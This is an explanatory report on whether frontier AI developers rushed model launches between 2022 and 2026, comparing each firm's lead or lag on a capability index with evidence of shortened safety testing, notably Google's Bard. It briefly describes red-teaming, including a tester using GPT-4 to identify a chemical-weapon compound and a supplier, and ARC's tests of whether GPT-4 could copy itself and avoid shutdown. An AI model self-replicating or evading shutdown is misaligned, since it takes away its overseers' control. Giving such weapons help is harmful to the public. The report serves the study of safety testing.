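# Rushed launches of frontier AI models, 2022 to 2026, and whether the firms behind them were ahead, level or behind

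## What is checked before a launch, and what counts as rushing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and each release puts pressure on the others to respond. Before releasing a model, its developer is supposed to find out what harm it could do, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. This work takes time, and since late 2022 employees, outside testers and journalists have accused several developers of cutting it short because of a rival. Some observers expect this of firms that are behind, some of firms that are level with a rival, and some of a leader protecting its position. Others think that certain firms rush whatever their position.

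### From a finished model to a release

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples and human ratings so that it gives the answers people prefer. Pre-deployment testing, which checks for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before a release, largely happens alongside fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) is an early and unusually full account of this testing.

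Some of the tests are automatic. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crimes, then used classifiers (programs that sort text) and human readers to measure how often the model complied. Staff can easily repeat such tests on successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), but the tests cover only dangers that someone has already thought of.

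Red-teaming is the less predictable part, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, as an attacker would. Some are staff, and others are external testers, meaning outside bodies or contractors that the developer gives access before release. OpenAI has used external testers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, was one of those who tested GPT-4. He connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it, according to Murgia's Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

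After a finding like White's, the developer works on fixes. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests and built classifiers to catch misuse after release. The red team then tested the model again, since a fix can fail or create a new weakness.

The developer decides whether to launch after seeing the test results. Several developers have partly bound themselves with a safety framework, their own written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example. Under the rule printed in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, with "high" and "critical" being the levels above. A firm can also change such rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting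 its framework in August 2026.

Developers can do more than approve or reject a launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what they do with test results: add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or investigate further. In a restricted release, the firm gives the model only to selected users or withholds some of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explained that further tests had put a new model in the company's highest category of cyber risk, so it needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version at all because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

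The last step is publishing the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls this a model card. Most outsiders learn about the testing only from this report, and the developer writing it wants to sell the model.

External testers do not fully solve that problem. Ziosi and colleagues point to research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. Such terms also favour quick, countable tests over slow ones. The arrangements have since become more serious. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside groups access to checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One group, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo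 to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the access still falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The checks have also moved earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before the company's own employees may use a new model for practical work, and another before its public release. Launches in 2022 and 2023 had fewer reviews, and it would be unfair to fault a firm for lacking one that no firm had yet introduced.

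### GPT-4's six months

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual example of long testing. The model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI said it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". It gave as a reason its worry about a race among developers in which safety standards would fall. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would help to slow such a race, but OpenAI did not wait. A few weeks after the launch, it acknowledged in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that later models might need longer than GPT-4 had.

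The six months covered product work as well as testing, since Fortune (2023) described the period as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. The outside experts worked part time. Murgia found that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. For fifty people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, which they could have completed in a single working week.

The repeated rounds of testing and retraining could not have fitted into a week. Testers found a problem, OpenAI retrained the model, and the testers checked whether the problem had gone. Several who worked on security told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over that time, and many of the red team thought the assessment was rigorous.

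GPT-4's pre-launch testing is a better baseline for length than for completeness. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model, given a little money and a cloud server, could earn more, set up copies of itself and avoid being shut down on its own. ARC found it ineffective at this. But ARC never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts, and it could not fine-tune the versions it did have. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning. ARC called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", in a remark quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The model was also still changing shortly before launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a version of 23 February 2023 as "non-final", and OpenAI's staff ran their own adversarial test of the launch version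 on 10 March, only days before the release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days, in an article reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025). A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

If the remark is accurate, a one-week test is likely to miss hidden abilities of this kind. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find a hidden ability on any given day, and that finding it takes them two months on average. A one-week test would then find it about one time in nine. This calculation is only an illustration, because the remark comes from one unnamed person who did not say which abilities these were, and nobody knows whether two months was typical or bad luck.

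Whether more testers would have helped depends on the reason for the delay, too. If the testers were slow because each gave the model only a few hours, a larger team working full time would have found the ability sooner. Extra people would have helped much less if testers first had to learn how to question the model, or to build tools for it as White did, or if the ability appeared only in a later checkpoint. Experience is also a reason to accept shorter tests, because once someone has found a danger in one model, staff can write an automatic test for it and run that on the next model in hours. A week may therefore be enough to check for known dangers, but it gives testers little chance of finding new ones, so a clean result is weak evidence that there are none.

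### What a firm can hurry

People who call a launch rushed may mean any of three things. The firm may have hurried the safety testing described above. It may have hurried the product and released a chatbot that was slow, made silly mistakes or lacked announced features. Or it may have hurried the documentation and released the model before the system card was ready.

A launch is often rushed in some of these respects but not others. A chatbot that gets its facts wrong on its first day may have passed every test for dangerous abilities, while a model that works well may have had almost none of those tests. Even within safety testing, one part can be long and another short, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. More than 100 outside red teamers had versions of it for several months, according to OpenAI's own account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima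 AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But the company's safety staff reportedly had little time for their own tests, and the system card is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

### Four signs of a rush, and how good the evidence is

A launch counts as rushed here if there is evidence that the firm shortened, skipped or overrode a step it would otherwise have taken, because of a deadline or a rival. Each launch is compared with the firm's own earlier practice and written rules, since there was no global standard for safety testing. Rushing is therefore easier to detect at a firm that made many public promises than at one that made none, which can hurry and leave hardly any evidence.

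Four signs are worth looking for.

- A launch date that the firm fixed before it had the test results, or moved forward. Every firm sets target dates, and a target does no harm as long as a bad result would still shift it. A source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* said that OpenAI planned the GPT-4o launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. This suggests a date that had stopped depending on the tests, but it does not prove it.
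- A test period shorter than the firm used to allow for comparable models. The reported cut to less than a week for some testers of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, is of this kind. The innocent explanation is better tools.
- A step that the firm skipped, or a warning that its managers overruled. OpenAI had committed itself to testing specially fine-tuned versions of its models, to see what a determined misuser could get out of them. According to the Financial Times it did so only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that its methods were the best available.
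- A safety document missing on launch day. Anyone can check this one by comparing two dates. It shows late paperwork, and the tests behind the paperwork may have been done on time or not at all.

The evidence for any of these can be strong or feeble, and it helps to grade it.

| Grade of evidence, strongest first | What it looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own admission | A named executive or an official publication confirms the fact | The firm picks the reason it gives |
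| Internal documents | Memos, messages or test schedules, from a leak or a court case | Whoever released them chose which ones |
| Several unnamed sources | People with direct knowledge agree, and the firm has had a chance to reply | They may share a grievance, or know only one corner of the work |
| One unnamed source, or a claim in a lawsuit | A single tester's memory, or a plaintiff's account before any ruling | Outsiders cannot check it |
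| Timing alone | Two launches close together | A long-planned date looks the same as a panicked one |

The Financial Times article on OpenAI's testing relies on eight people familiar with the process, so it ranks in the middle of the table. The remark about GPT-4's two months ranks one step lower, as does California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, in which the state's attorney general alleged a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety. The suit is one side's accusation, though a trial may bring out internal documents that would be stronger evidence.

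A charge of rushing makes two claims: that the firm cut something, and that a date or a rival made it do so. The evidence for the two is seldom equally strong. OpenAI in effect admitted the first for its 2025 models when it told the Financial Times that its evaluations now took less time. It attributed this to automated tests and other efficiencies, while the newspaper's sources blamed competition. The shorter tests are therefore close to certain, but the motive is disputed. The gap in evidence is wider for a late system card, because the public dates establish the delay but not its cause.

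### Why a short gap between models proves little

Timing is last in the table because release dates alone can mislead, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the red team was already testing GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 was released in mid-March 2023, so someone who had only the two release dates might conclude that OpenAI had thrown it together in the three and a half months after ChatGPT's success.

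Developers prepare several models at once, so the time between two releases does not show how long either was tested. A small update to a model that testers already know well also needs less testing than a new model with new abilities. A firm that launches days after a rival may have hurried to respond, or it may have had a tested model ready and chosen when to release it, which is ordinary marketing.

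The more useful figure is how long testers had a near-final version before release, compared with how long the same firm allowed for its previous comparable model. Firms rarely publish this. Most of what outsiders know comes from testers who talked to reporters, and for many launches no testers have done so.

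## Who was ahead and who was behind, 2022 to 2026

Whether a firm was behind, level or ahead when it decided to launch can be judged by how capable its best model was, how it was doing in the market, or what its managers believed. These measures can give different results, because the firm with the best model may have few users, and managers at the firm with the most users may still fear a rival.

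### Capability

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, for example in mathematics or programming. No single benchmark can compare models from 2023 with models from 2026, since a test that is hard enough for the newer ones would defeat nearly all the older ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from the results that overlap. It assumes that they fit an S-shaped curve:

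expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks.

Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gap is meant to be equally large anywhere on the scale. Developers can inflate a model's score by training it to do well on popular benchmarks. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index, so the same model can have different scores in different editions.

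Dividing a gap in points by the rate at which the best score was rising gives the gap in time. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year, which is the better rate to use for 2023 and most of 2024.

### One firm in three positions

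On 1 December 2025, OpenAI was level with Google or slightly behind on capability. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro two weeks earlier. In the mid-2026 edition of its index, Epoch AI scored that model at 153.4 and OpenAI's best released model, GPT-5 Pro, at 150.5. The gap of 2.9 points equals about eleven weeks of progress at 14 points a year, or ten weeks at 15.

OpenAI was ahead in the market. It reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google's Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). The gap was larger than these figures suggest, because monthly counts include people who don't use the app every week. OpenAI also expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year.

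OpenAI's managers nevertheless felt threatened. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. A week earlier he had warned staff to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's recovery. According to Goldman, OpenAI might have worried despite its 800 million users because it was spending far more cash than it took in and counting on raising another $100 billion, so it had to keep investors convinced that it was growing.

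The code red memo is ambiguous evidence of fear, though. Altman also wrote in it that OpenAI would release a new model the following week, and that this model beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. He apparently thought that OpenAI was about to retake the lead in capability and that the danger lay in the product. A chief executive may also declare an emergency to make staff work harder, whatever he privately thinks of the competition, so memos are weaker evidence of what managers believed than of what they told their staff.

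Before its next launch, OpenAI was level with its rivals in model capability, ahead in users and, according to Altman's memos, trying not to fall behind. Anyone arguing about who rushes therefore has to choose a measure before looking at the launches. The labels "leader", "level" and "trailing" refer here to capability, because it is the only measure available for most of the dates. Users and memos help to explain why a firm acted as it did.

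### 2022 and early 2023

The index is of little use for the months around ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes rough estimates for a few models from 2022. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model family behind the first ChatGPT, scores 118.6 (90% interval 104 to 122), and PaLM, a large model that Google had built but not released, scores 114.6 (99 to 119). The intervals overlap so much that either firm could have been ahead.

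The evidence on whether Google was ahead in 2022 is mixed. Goldman recalls that most observers that year considered Google the world leader in AI research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, and its search engine gave it far more users. Yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that Google's chatbot had not been ready when ChatGPT came out, and that Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". Google responded to ChatGPT with a code red of its own.

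OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 but not yet released it. Google seems to have had nothing similar, since PaLM 2, which it released nine months after GPT-4 finished training, scored about 11 points lower. OpenAI was therefore probably well ahead in capability by November 2022, though most outsiders still thought Google was ahead.

### The two leading firms at eight dates

The table compares the best released models of the two leading firms at dates relevant to the launches discussed later. The scores come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026, and the last column is calculated from them. Except in the first and third rows, each date falls before the launch, because a new model changes its developer's position.

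| Date | Firm ahead | Next firm | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023, GPT-4 released | OpenAI, GPT-4, 126.2 | Google, PaLM 2, 114.7 (released in May) | 11.5 | about 12 |
| 12 May 2024, the day before GPT-4o | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 released | OpenAI, o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek, R1, 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
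| 24 March 2025, before Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, o1, 142.7 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 15 April 2025, the day before o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | OpenAI, o1, 142.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 December 2025, OpenAI's code red | Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 February 2026, the day before two rival launches | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
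| 13 August 2026, the last scores before autumn | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

GPT-4's 11.5-point lead was exceptional. At 6 points a year, it would equal nearly two years of progress, but that conversion is unreliable for so large a gap and such uncertain scores. The table instead gives the time rivals actually needed to catch up. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. OpenAI could not have known in March 2023 that its lead would last so long.

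Among later models, OpenAI's o1 stayed on top longest, at 98 days, and the typical lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI was seldom out of first place for long. Going by release dates, it had the top-scoring model for about 85% of the time from March 2023 to early June 2026, while Google had it for about six weeks in total. Because OpenAI was so often ahead, even if narrowly, finding many rushed launches by the nominal leader would not show that leading makes a firm rush.

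In spring 2024 at least three firms were close together. The table omits Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because Epoch AI's earliest score for it is for a version dated the day after GPT-4o. That version scored 127.2, between the best models OpenAI and Anthropic had the day before. The intervals around all these scores are several points wide, so their order could easily be wrong.

January 2025 is the hardest date to classify. On the 19th, OpenAI's nearest rival was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than six months behind o1. The next day the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, and the gap fell to two and a half months. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes R1 as closing in on American models that were only months old. But R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. DeepSeek may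 therefore have been further behind than R1's score indicates.

OpenAI also had an unreleased model, o3, which it had announced in December 2024 and would release in April 2025. The April version scored 147.1 on the ECI, about six months ahead of R1. The version OpenAI had in January has no ECI score and was probably weaker. Still, managers deciding how to respond to DeepSeek knew about o3, so OpenAI's real lead was probably longer than two and a half months.

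The scores in the table end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so they don't cover that autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a separate index, found Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks third in AI tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November newer versions of those two models held the top two places on that index, with Google third. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index use different benchmarks, so models tied on one may not be tied on the other, and the ECI's rate of points a year cannot be used to convert gaps on the Artificial Analysis index into months.

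### Firms further back

Some of the launches discussed later came from firms outside the top two. The next table shows how far each firm was behind the world's best model just before its launch, and where it stood afterward.

| Firm and new model | Own best score before | Best score of any firm | Months behind before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 136.2 | 142.7 (OpenAI) | 5.6 | 1.7 months ahead |
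| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | 129.0 | 144.6 (Google) | 13.4 | 9.9 months behind |
| xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | 141.0 | 147.5 (OpenAI) | 5.5 | 0.5 months behind |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 150.0 | 155.1 (OpenAI) | 4.4 | 1.1 months behind |

Google and xAI each made up nearly half a year in one release. Judged by the new models, both firms were level, although they had decided to launch while their released models were well behind. But a firm that is about to release a model has already tested it and knows roughly how good it is. Google's managers knew in March 2025 that they were catching up, even if nobody outside did. Scores of released models therefore make a firm look further behind than its managers think it is in the last weeks before a launch.

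In February 2026, Anthropic was 4.4 months behind when compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2 that uses more computing for each answer. Compared with the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3, it was 2.9 months behind.

### Why three months, and what happens with one or six

A firm counts here as the leader if it was more than about three months ahead of its nearest rival when it decided to launch. Firms within three months of each other are level, and a firm more than three months behind the leader is trailing. The threshold is a judgement, but no model after GPT-4 stayed on top for much more than three months, so a firm less than three months behind could reasonably hope to take the lead with its next release.

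At 14 points a year, three months is 3.5 points, about as wide as the 90% interval around a single score in late 2025. A stricter rule, such as one month (1.2 points), would need more precision than the index has. The editions of the index that Epoch AI published in mid-2026 and September 2026 put Google about two and a half months ahead of OpenAI in late 2025. An earlier edition, in Epoch AI's study of the speed-up, gives Google 154.0 and OpenAI 150.3, a gap of just over three months, so under that edition Google was the leader and OpenAI was trailing. The two later editions differ on which firm was first in summer 2026. The mid-2026 edition puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and the September edition puts it 0.8 points behind.

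The labels depend a good deal on the threshold. Under a one-month rule, the top two firms were level on only two of the eight dates, in March 2025 and August 2026. Under a three-month rule, they were level on seven, all except March 2023. A six-month rule gives the same results for the top two, but in the second table Google, xAI and Anthropic become level and only Meta is behind. Of the twelve comparisons in the two tables, two are level under the one-month rule, seven under the three-month rule and ten under the six-month rule.

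Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly said on 30 November 2026 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He had a reason to stress how close the race was, because he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice. The index supports his claim about the American firms, at least for the top two. It shows a smaller gap for the best Chinese model of August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it puts about four and a half months behind, though tuning to the benchmarks may account for part of the difference from his estimate.

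If "a few months" means up to six, nearly every launch since 2024 came from a level firm. That includes both rushed and careful launches, so the evidence would seem to support the view that evenly matched firms rush, whatever the firms had done. The three-month rule reduces this problem but still leaves few clear leaders after GPT-4. The view that leaders rush therefore has to be tested mostly on ChatGPT, on OpenAI's uncertain position in January 2025, and on firms that led in users rather than capability.

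### What the firms could see

Managers did not consult these scores before most of the launches. Epoch AI anchored the present scale to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and calculated the scores for earlier models afterwards. Epoch AI describes its record of who led as retrospective. By 2026 at least one firm had a similar measure for internal use. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

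Before that, firms had to judge their position from published benchmark results, user numbers, rumours and private tests of their own models. A firm that wrongly thinks it is behind may hurry as much as one that is. The index shows that OpenAI and Google were about ten weeks apart in December 2025, but only memos and testimony can show whether that gap worried anyone.

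## The view that trailing firms rush, and Google's launch of Bard

A firm that is behind has reason to hurry. If it tests carefully and releases late, it will probably stay behind, so it loses little by gambling on speed. If the gamble works, it wins customers from the leader. Waiting also puts at risk any older business it owns that the new technology could replace.

Put as a calculation, hurrying pays when

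extra chance of catching up × value of catching up > extra chance of an accident × cost of an accident

Suppose that cutting a month of testing raises a firm's chance of catching up from 10% to 20%, and adds five percentage points to its chance of a serious accident. Rushing is then worthwhile for the firm unless an accident would hurt it more than twice as much as catching up would help it. For a young company with few users and little reputation to lose, rushing is easily worth the risk. A leader gains less from extra speed because it already has the customers, and an accident would hurt it more.

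The view also predicts that firms will hurry most when they are behind but could still catch up. Saving a month on testing may be decisive for a firm two months behind but does little for one two years behind.

An established business gives a trailing firm reasons both to rush and to wait. Google earned $149 billion from search in 2021, more than half its revenue, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022). Catching up in chatbots was therefore very valuable, but people used the search engine because they trusted it, so a bad chatbot could damage it. Days after ChatGPT came out, Fortune (2022) argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had plenty of time and money, and little to gain from rushing out a product that could reduce trust or revenue. By that reasoning, a young firm would risk a rushed launch but a rich one would wait, even if it was behind.

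### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other player for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps.

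Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds themselves.

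A setback at the end could wipe out the winner's earnings. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected players facing a 90% maximum risk to be more careful than players facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. After seeing how the first players behaved, they added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

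The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing the data. Such analyses are more likely to find a pattern by chance. This one covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. The effect is just significant at the usual 5% level in the full version of the analysis that accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the full version that leaves it out (p = 0.113).

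If the effect is real, it is moderate. Starting from the average rate of 58%, a player one step behind would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time and a player one step ahead about 51%. The effect also depends on the players' previous moves, and the table gives it for each combination, calculated from the coefficients of the version with the first move. Odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

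| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both players Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who were behind took more risks than those ahead only when they had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead took more risks. The statistical evidence that a player's own last move changes the effect of position (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the paper's title.

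The rival's last move was a better predictor than position. A player who had just chosen Safe and was about level had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002 with the first move and p = 0.001 without). This result is not entirely secure, because both the rival's move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) narrowly missed the 5% standard in the researchers' preregistered model.

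Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers because of the game's rules. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, and the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. The difference is therefore not evidence that recklessness pays or that leaders are the reckless ones. The rules also mean that a player who is ahead probably favours Unsafe anyway. This probably explains why Fernández Domingos and Han found, in simpler versions of the analysis, that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly, but not significantly, more often.

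The game's rules also favour the view. Only a winner can suffer the setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by gambling. A firm that releases a harmful chatbot faces the consequences even if it never catches up, and so do its users, whom the game leaves out. The players also had no older business. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that being behind makes people take risks, and somewhat better evidence that they copy a rival who takes them.

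### Google before ChatGPT

Google built LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grant and Metz, reporting for The New York Times in December 2022, judged that it could rival ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, explains why Google had not released it. LaMDA could be inaccurate, biased or disturbing, and Google thought that releasing it in that state would be irresponsible and would harm its reputation. A chatbot also had no obvious place for advertisements, which brought in about 80% of Google's revenue.

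Former employees instead told Kahn that Google had become too comfortable and bureaucratic to launch anything quickly. The presenters of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how much of the delay was about safety and how much about the product. He replied that it was "tough to say", according to the transcript, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023).

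A firm that drops a pointless approval meeting has not cut safety, which matters for judging what came next. Google's formal checks were also less extensive than its slowness suggests. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included some of the cloud division's products and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. The two leaders of Google's ethical AI team had left in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute that several workers described as a turning point. Google then promised to double its AI ethics staff.

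### From the code red to the release

ChatGPT was an immediate success when it came out on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management declared a code red. Grant and Metz had a memo and an audio recording showing that Pichai had redirected the work of numerous groups. Until a conference in May 2023, staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content and misuse) and other departments were to help build and release AI products.

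Search Engine Journal reported that Pichai later denied issuing a code red but said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He also said he had asked teams to move with urgency. The disagreement is about who used the phrase, so it does little to weaken the evidence that Google changed its priorities.

Google also gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation that drew on more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president responsible, recalled that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast". The deadline is one sign of a rush, because Google chose it before anyone could know how the product would do in tests.

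In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal that quotes her directly. Google scored products on several measures before launch. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough where the team would normally want 99%. Her figures were approximate, and Google has not published its chatbot's score, so nobody outside the company knows how far it used the lower standard.

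Google announced the chatbot, called Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and just before Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Google was already describing Bard as "experimental", Fortune (2023) reported. In a screenshot in the announcement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth had taken one in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists pointed out the error, according to Kahn.

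After the announcement, Google's employees were still testing Bard ahead of its public release. One wrote in an internal group in February that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. Shortly before the public release, another tester called Bard "a pathological liar". One reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, Mollman (2023) reported that in early March the head of Bard reassured worried colleagues that it was a collaborative service and "not search".

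Google was also short of human ratings for fine-tuning. OpenAI could learn from its many millions of users, while Google relied on contractors. One contractor said that raters had as little as five minutes for a detailed answer on a subject such as the origins of the American Civil War. Several feared that flawed ratings would make Bard unsafe, but they were not neutral, since they raised this in a labour complaint after losing their jobs. Kahn reports Google's reply that the ratings were only one of many sources of data and that the dispute was between the contractors and their employer.

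The most serious allegation is that Gennai overruled a risk assessment by members of her team in March. They had concluded that Bard might do harm and should not be released yet. Bloomberg's article in Insurance Journal attributes the allegation to people with knowledge of the episode. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterward. Gennai gave Bloomberg a different account. She said that she had added further risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

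In her reply, Gennai attributes the decision to several managers rather than one. She doesn't contradict the claims that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and that Google launched it anyway. Managers may have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, but her account doesn't show how far the added safeguards addressed the objection. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams doing that work. Those teams had lost at least three people in January's layoffs, including the head of governance and programs. Other employees told Bloomberg they thought that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

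Despite these disagreements, Bard counts as a rushed launch. A named manager confirmed that senior leaders went ahead after receiving the critical evaluation, and internal documents show that staff objected before the release. The evidence about motive is also unusually good, because Gennai connected the lower standards with the need for speed, and the workers attributed that need to ChatGPT.

### Behind in chatbots, ahead in search

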